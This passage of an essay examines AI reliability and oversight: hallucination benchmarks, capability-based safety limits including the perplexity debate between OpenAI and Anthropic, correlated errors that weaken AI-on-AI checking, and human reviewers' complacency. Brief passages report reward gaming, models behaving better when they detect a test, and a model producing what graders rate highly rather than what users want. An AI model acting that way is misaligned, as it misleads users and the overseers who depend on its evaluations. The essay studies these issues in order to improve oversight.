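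The model's other assumptions are favorable to AI. Its system gives the best possible answer based on the information it has, and users who can detect errors do so perfectly. The consultants at BCG had a worse problem than missing information, because GPT-4's wrong answers were persuasive.

### How often do models guess?

An AI system could supply the missing information itself by declining to answer when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and software. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains that a model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets zero for admitting that it doesn't know. Under these rules, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. Ordinary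 tests don't penalize wrong answers, so a developer who trains a model to do well on them will tend to produce one that guesses.

Artificial Analysis also calculates what it calls a hallucination rate. It takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its late-October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

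These differences would matter a lot to someone checking answers. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a user's questions correctly, so a test that counted only right answers would give them the same score. If one guesses on 59% of the remaining questions and the other on 4%, the first will give 118 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and the second will give eight. About one in eight of the first model's answers will be wrong, compared with one in 100 of the second's.

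A strong model can still guess often. When The Decoder reported on the test's first results in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of 40 models, with 53% of answers correct, but had a hallucination rate of 88%. Google's latest models guess far less, so this tendency can change within about a year.

A low rate alone does not make a model trustworthy, because the model could achieve it by declining too many questions, including some it would have answered correctly. The test also covers facts, and a model may be able to detect that it lacks a fact but have no comparable sign that it has miscounted the mugs in a photograph.

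Morris and colleagues suggest publishing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses, and having models warn users or recommend a different model when a request falls in a weak area. They accept that this could confuse people. It would also work only for weak areas the developer had already found. Users with narrow jobs could build a partial profile themselves by recording which kinds of request go wrong, but Gans shows that such learning is slow when there are many kinds of task and reliability changes sharply between similar ones.

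### Why safety tests look at abilities separately

Unlike a user, who wants to know whether an answer is right, a regulator wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous, even if it is unreliable at most other things.

An overall score can easily hide a large gain in one field. If the score is an average over ten fields, a model whose hacking score jumps from 50 to 90 while its other scores stay the same gains four points overall. So does a model that improves by four points in every field. The overall score shows the same gain for both, but the first model may urgently need new safeguards.

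AI companies' safety frameworks therefore name particular dangerous abilities in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with only basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers can ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. This measures how much the model helps a person, which matters more for misuse than what the model can do alone.

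A model's risk ratings can differ from one field to another. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "critical" for cybersecurity risk but "high" for biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released with a "high" rating for the ability to speed up AI development.

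Morris and colleagues think regulators should also monitor the capability floor, the level of a model's weakest abilities. Current frameworks focus on spikes, or unusually strong abilities. But a complex attack requires several abilities at once, so improving a model's weakest one can make the attack feasible even if its strongest abilities haven't changed.

The floor is useful here only if it covers the abilities the attack requires. A model's worst result on a broad list of tasks might be in counting objects in pictures, which has little to do with most cyberattacks. Morris and colleagues also argue that a higher general floor makes new dangerous spikes more likely, because it gives specialised abilities more to build on. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it, and they say the link between measures of jaggedness and actual risks still needs research.

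Regulators would also have to choose which abilities to list. Categories from the psychology of human thinking are few enough to be manageable, but they could miss abilities that people don't have. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret but much longer; one European list has about 14,000 skills. A third option is to track what people use AI for, but this would show a danger only after people had started using AI in that way. Access to tools complicates all three options, because a model with a calculator, a search engine and the ability to run code has different weaknesses from the same model without them.

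Tests of named abilities have a more basic limitation. They can only find dangers that somebody thought to test for.

### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise over time, but a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They favour perplexity as a measure, alongside other evaluations.

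Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The higher the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually come next, the lower its perplexity. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the pretraining loss because it reflects the stage of training before reinforcement learning.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses below. The third column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

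| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

Pachocki mainly argues that pretraining produces abilities nobody planned, and that particular tests go out of date and may not cover the next surprise, whereas developers have tracked loss for years. Older tests have certainly gone out of date. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 and then stopped being informative, since about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A legal limit tied to that test would be useless now. METR also reports that the abilities relevant to AI research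 are getting harder to measure.

But the number doesn't identify the new abilities. Nobody predicted which skills would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A regulator who knew that a model had reached 0.69 would have reason to expect new abilities, but wouldn't know whether to test its skill at biology, hacking or deceiving people.

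Pachocki's measure also relies on one of the models' strongest abilities, predicting OpenAI's own code. He acknowledges that code would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what they were trained on. The same could be true of a future model with an unusual balance of abilities.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he objected to basing a limit on it, mainly because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its loss.

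The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's models. Kaplan compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures appear in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese-language news report from IT之家.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
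|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also improved at almost identical losses, scoring 130, 133 and 140. thezvi notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved enormously.

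Kaplan warns, according to IT之家, that a limit on loss might also lead companies to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic's larger models misbehaved less in its automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that is a real improvement, a rule that favoured smaller pretrained models would make the problem worse. But stronger models are also better at recognising when they are being tested, so the lower scores may partly reflect models behaving better when they notice a test.

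Others have raised practical objections. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's head of AI pointed out that companies use different text and tokens, so their losses are not comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers added that a low score doesn't show that a model is accurate. Pachocki had already acknowledged that comparing companies is difficult and that loss leaves out progress made after pretraining.

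Simple limits based on computing power, the most common alternative, have similar weaknesses. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. A rule based on that number could miss some very capable models.

The two sides are closer than their argument over perplexity suggests. OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside perplexity, and Kaplan is willing to share loss data. According to Faisal, he would combine a capability index measured after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also embed outside auditors in the companies, because outsiders can't test models they can't access.

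Kaplan's figures show that a high loss doesn't prove a model is safe, but they don't refute Pachocki's argument that a model with very low loss may have abilities nobody has tested for. A very low loss could therefore be a good reason to search more widely for dangerous abilities, though it would be a mistake to skip that search because the loss is high. Kaplan's preferred capability index includes the effects of reinforcement learning, but because it is a single number, it would hide a spike in hacking ability just as the average over ten fields would. The direct tests therefore matter more than the choice of index.

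### When one AI checks another

Nobody has time to read everything AI systems produce, so companies increasingly use AI to check AI. This can work well. In the experiment where agents tried to write research papers, an AI reviewer raised many of the objections that human experts later made. Criticising a paper can be easier than writing a good one, so a checker does not have to be better than the system it checks.

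Checking one model with another is useful only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, 30 from random slips and 20 from a valley, an area where the model is weak. A checker that catches 90% of all errors will miss five. But if the checker has the same valley, it will catch 27 of the slips and none of the other errors, so it will miss 23. A third model with the same valley will catch most of the remaining slips but none of the 20 valley errors, and the agreement of all three models will make those 20 answers look unusually reliable.

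Research suggests that language models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a test of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

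Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and architectures. Using another company's model as a second check is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They developed a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models used as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A company that used one model to grade several others could end up choosing the one most like the judge.

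More encouragingly, they also found that when a weaker model labeled examples to train a stronger one, the stronger model improved more if the two had different knowledge. How a checker differs from the system it checks can therefore matter more than its overall strength.

The pattern may extend to questions without a single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that different models gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. AI judges also matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about a response. The similarity suggests that a panel of models may offer less variety than its size implies, but it isn't evidence of shared errors, because similar responses can all be good.

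These studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, so today's models could share fewer errors, or more. Current models differ widely in how often they guess, but two models can guess at different rates and still fail on the same questions. Visual perception is probably a shared weakness now, since it caused most of the errors on *Humanity's First Exam*. Asking a second language model to count the objects in a picture again would be a weak check, whereas a specialised counting program might be a good one even if it could do nothing else.

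A model can also learn to produce work that its checker rates highly but that doesn't serve the user. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi says GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but training a model on a checker's verdicts would make the problem worse, because the model will improve at whatever the checker rewards, including mistakes the checker overlooks.

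### Checking work that nobody understands

Formal proof avoids most of these problems. The Lean checker that verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no mathematical ability that could share Claude's weaknesses, so mathematicians could accept the proof without knowing where else Claude fails. A very uneven system can therefore produce dependable results.

Checking an AI's formal proofs by computer works even when the AI is far stronger than its overseers, which is unusual for a form of oversight. A longer proof only takes more computing time to check, whereas a person reviewing a legal argument has to understand it, so the review gets harder as the argument gets more sophisticated.

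People still have to decide what the computer should check, which is often harder outside mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, but a formal description of what a hospital's booking system should do might be thousands of lines long and contain mistakes. The system could then meet its description and still double-book the operating theatre.

Elsewhere, computers can check only parts of the work. A program can confirm that every case cited in a legal memo exists and that every quotation matches its source. That would catch invented cases, a common fault of earlier language models, but not a bad argument. A program can also confirm that the totals in a company's accounts add up, but not that a forecast is sensible. These partial checks let people spend their time on what a program cannot check. But readers who see that a memo's 40 citations have been verified may assume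 that somebody has verified its conclusion too.

People can check some results by waiting. A weather forecast proves right or wrong within days, so a forecasting model can build a track record on the same work it will be used for. A track record is harder to build when results take years or when every decision is different. An AI that recommends where to build a factory may never have a comparable record, because nobody will find out what would have happened at the other sites.

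When neither method is possible, people can check a sample thoroughly. If an expert examines 60 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the overall error rate is probably below 5%, because a higher rate would produce such a clean sample less than one time in 20. But if the AI always fails at one kind of task that makes up 1% of the work, the expert has a 55% chance of missing it. Using five of the 60 checks on each of 12 kinds of task would be certain to expose the failure if that task were one of the 12.

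Gans similarly recommends reporting the worst test results by group as well as the average. But it is hard to know how to group the tasks. If a valley covers only half of a group, five checks still have a 97% chance of finding it, but if it covers a twentieth, they will usually miss it. Since AI can fail on only one of two tasks that look the same to people, the groups that seem natural to an overseer may be the wrong ones.

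None of these substitutes can give as much assurance as proof checking. A sample can be used to estimate how often the AI fails, but not to tell whether any particular answer outside the sample is right. That may be enough for product descriptions but not for drug doses, where someone able to judge each case still has to check it.

### Do gaps keep people in charge?

Valleys could help oversight by keeping people involved. Toner expects that people may keep making up for AI's weaknesses for a long time, and therefore thinks researchers should pay more attention to how people and AI work together, including the trust between them. Morris and colleagues suggest that very jagged systems are more likely to work alongside people than to replace them. A more even system might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly.

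People who see a model answer hard questions well tend to trust it with easier ones too. Morris and colleagues warn that users may therefore overestimate how well a system does at its weakest tasks and rely on it too much.

The two arguments are compatible because people can be involved in the work without overseeing it. Because of the valleys, people still do the tasks that AI does badly, but to oversee AI they must check the tasks it seems to do well. A laboratory technician who carries out an experiment that AI designed is essential to the project but may have no opportunity to question the design. Even a manager who has to approve every recommendation may do so with little scrutiny.

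The experiments described earlier give more support to the worry about trust. Many consultants, including some whose training had warned them about the problem, accepted GPT-4's wrong answer on a case they could have solved. Experienced programmers misjudged whether AI was saving them time. Some evidence points the other way, since Alibaba's best customer service agents were sceptical of their assistant and used it sparingly. But they already knew their job very well, and a newcomer who learned it with AI might not develop the same judgment.

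Checking also gets harder as AI improves, if it still fails occasionally. Suppose a person reviews 20 answers a day. If one answer in ten is wrong, they will find about two errors every day and have good reason to stay alert. If one in 200 is wrong, they will go about two weeks between errors and may naturally start skimming. The more reliable AI is still much safer overall, but the reviewer is more likely to miss the errors it does make.

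It is uncertain how well people can be kept alert in such a job. One sensible precaution is to have them form their own view of the most important cases before they see the AI's answer, as some of the more successful consultants did. Another is to slip known errors into the work and count how many the reviewers catch. The organisation would then at least know whether its human oversight was working, which it can't learn just from a person approving every answer.
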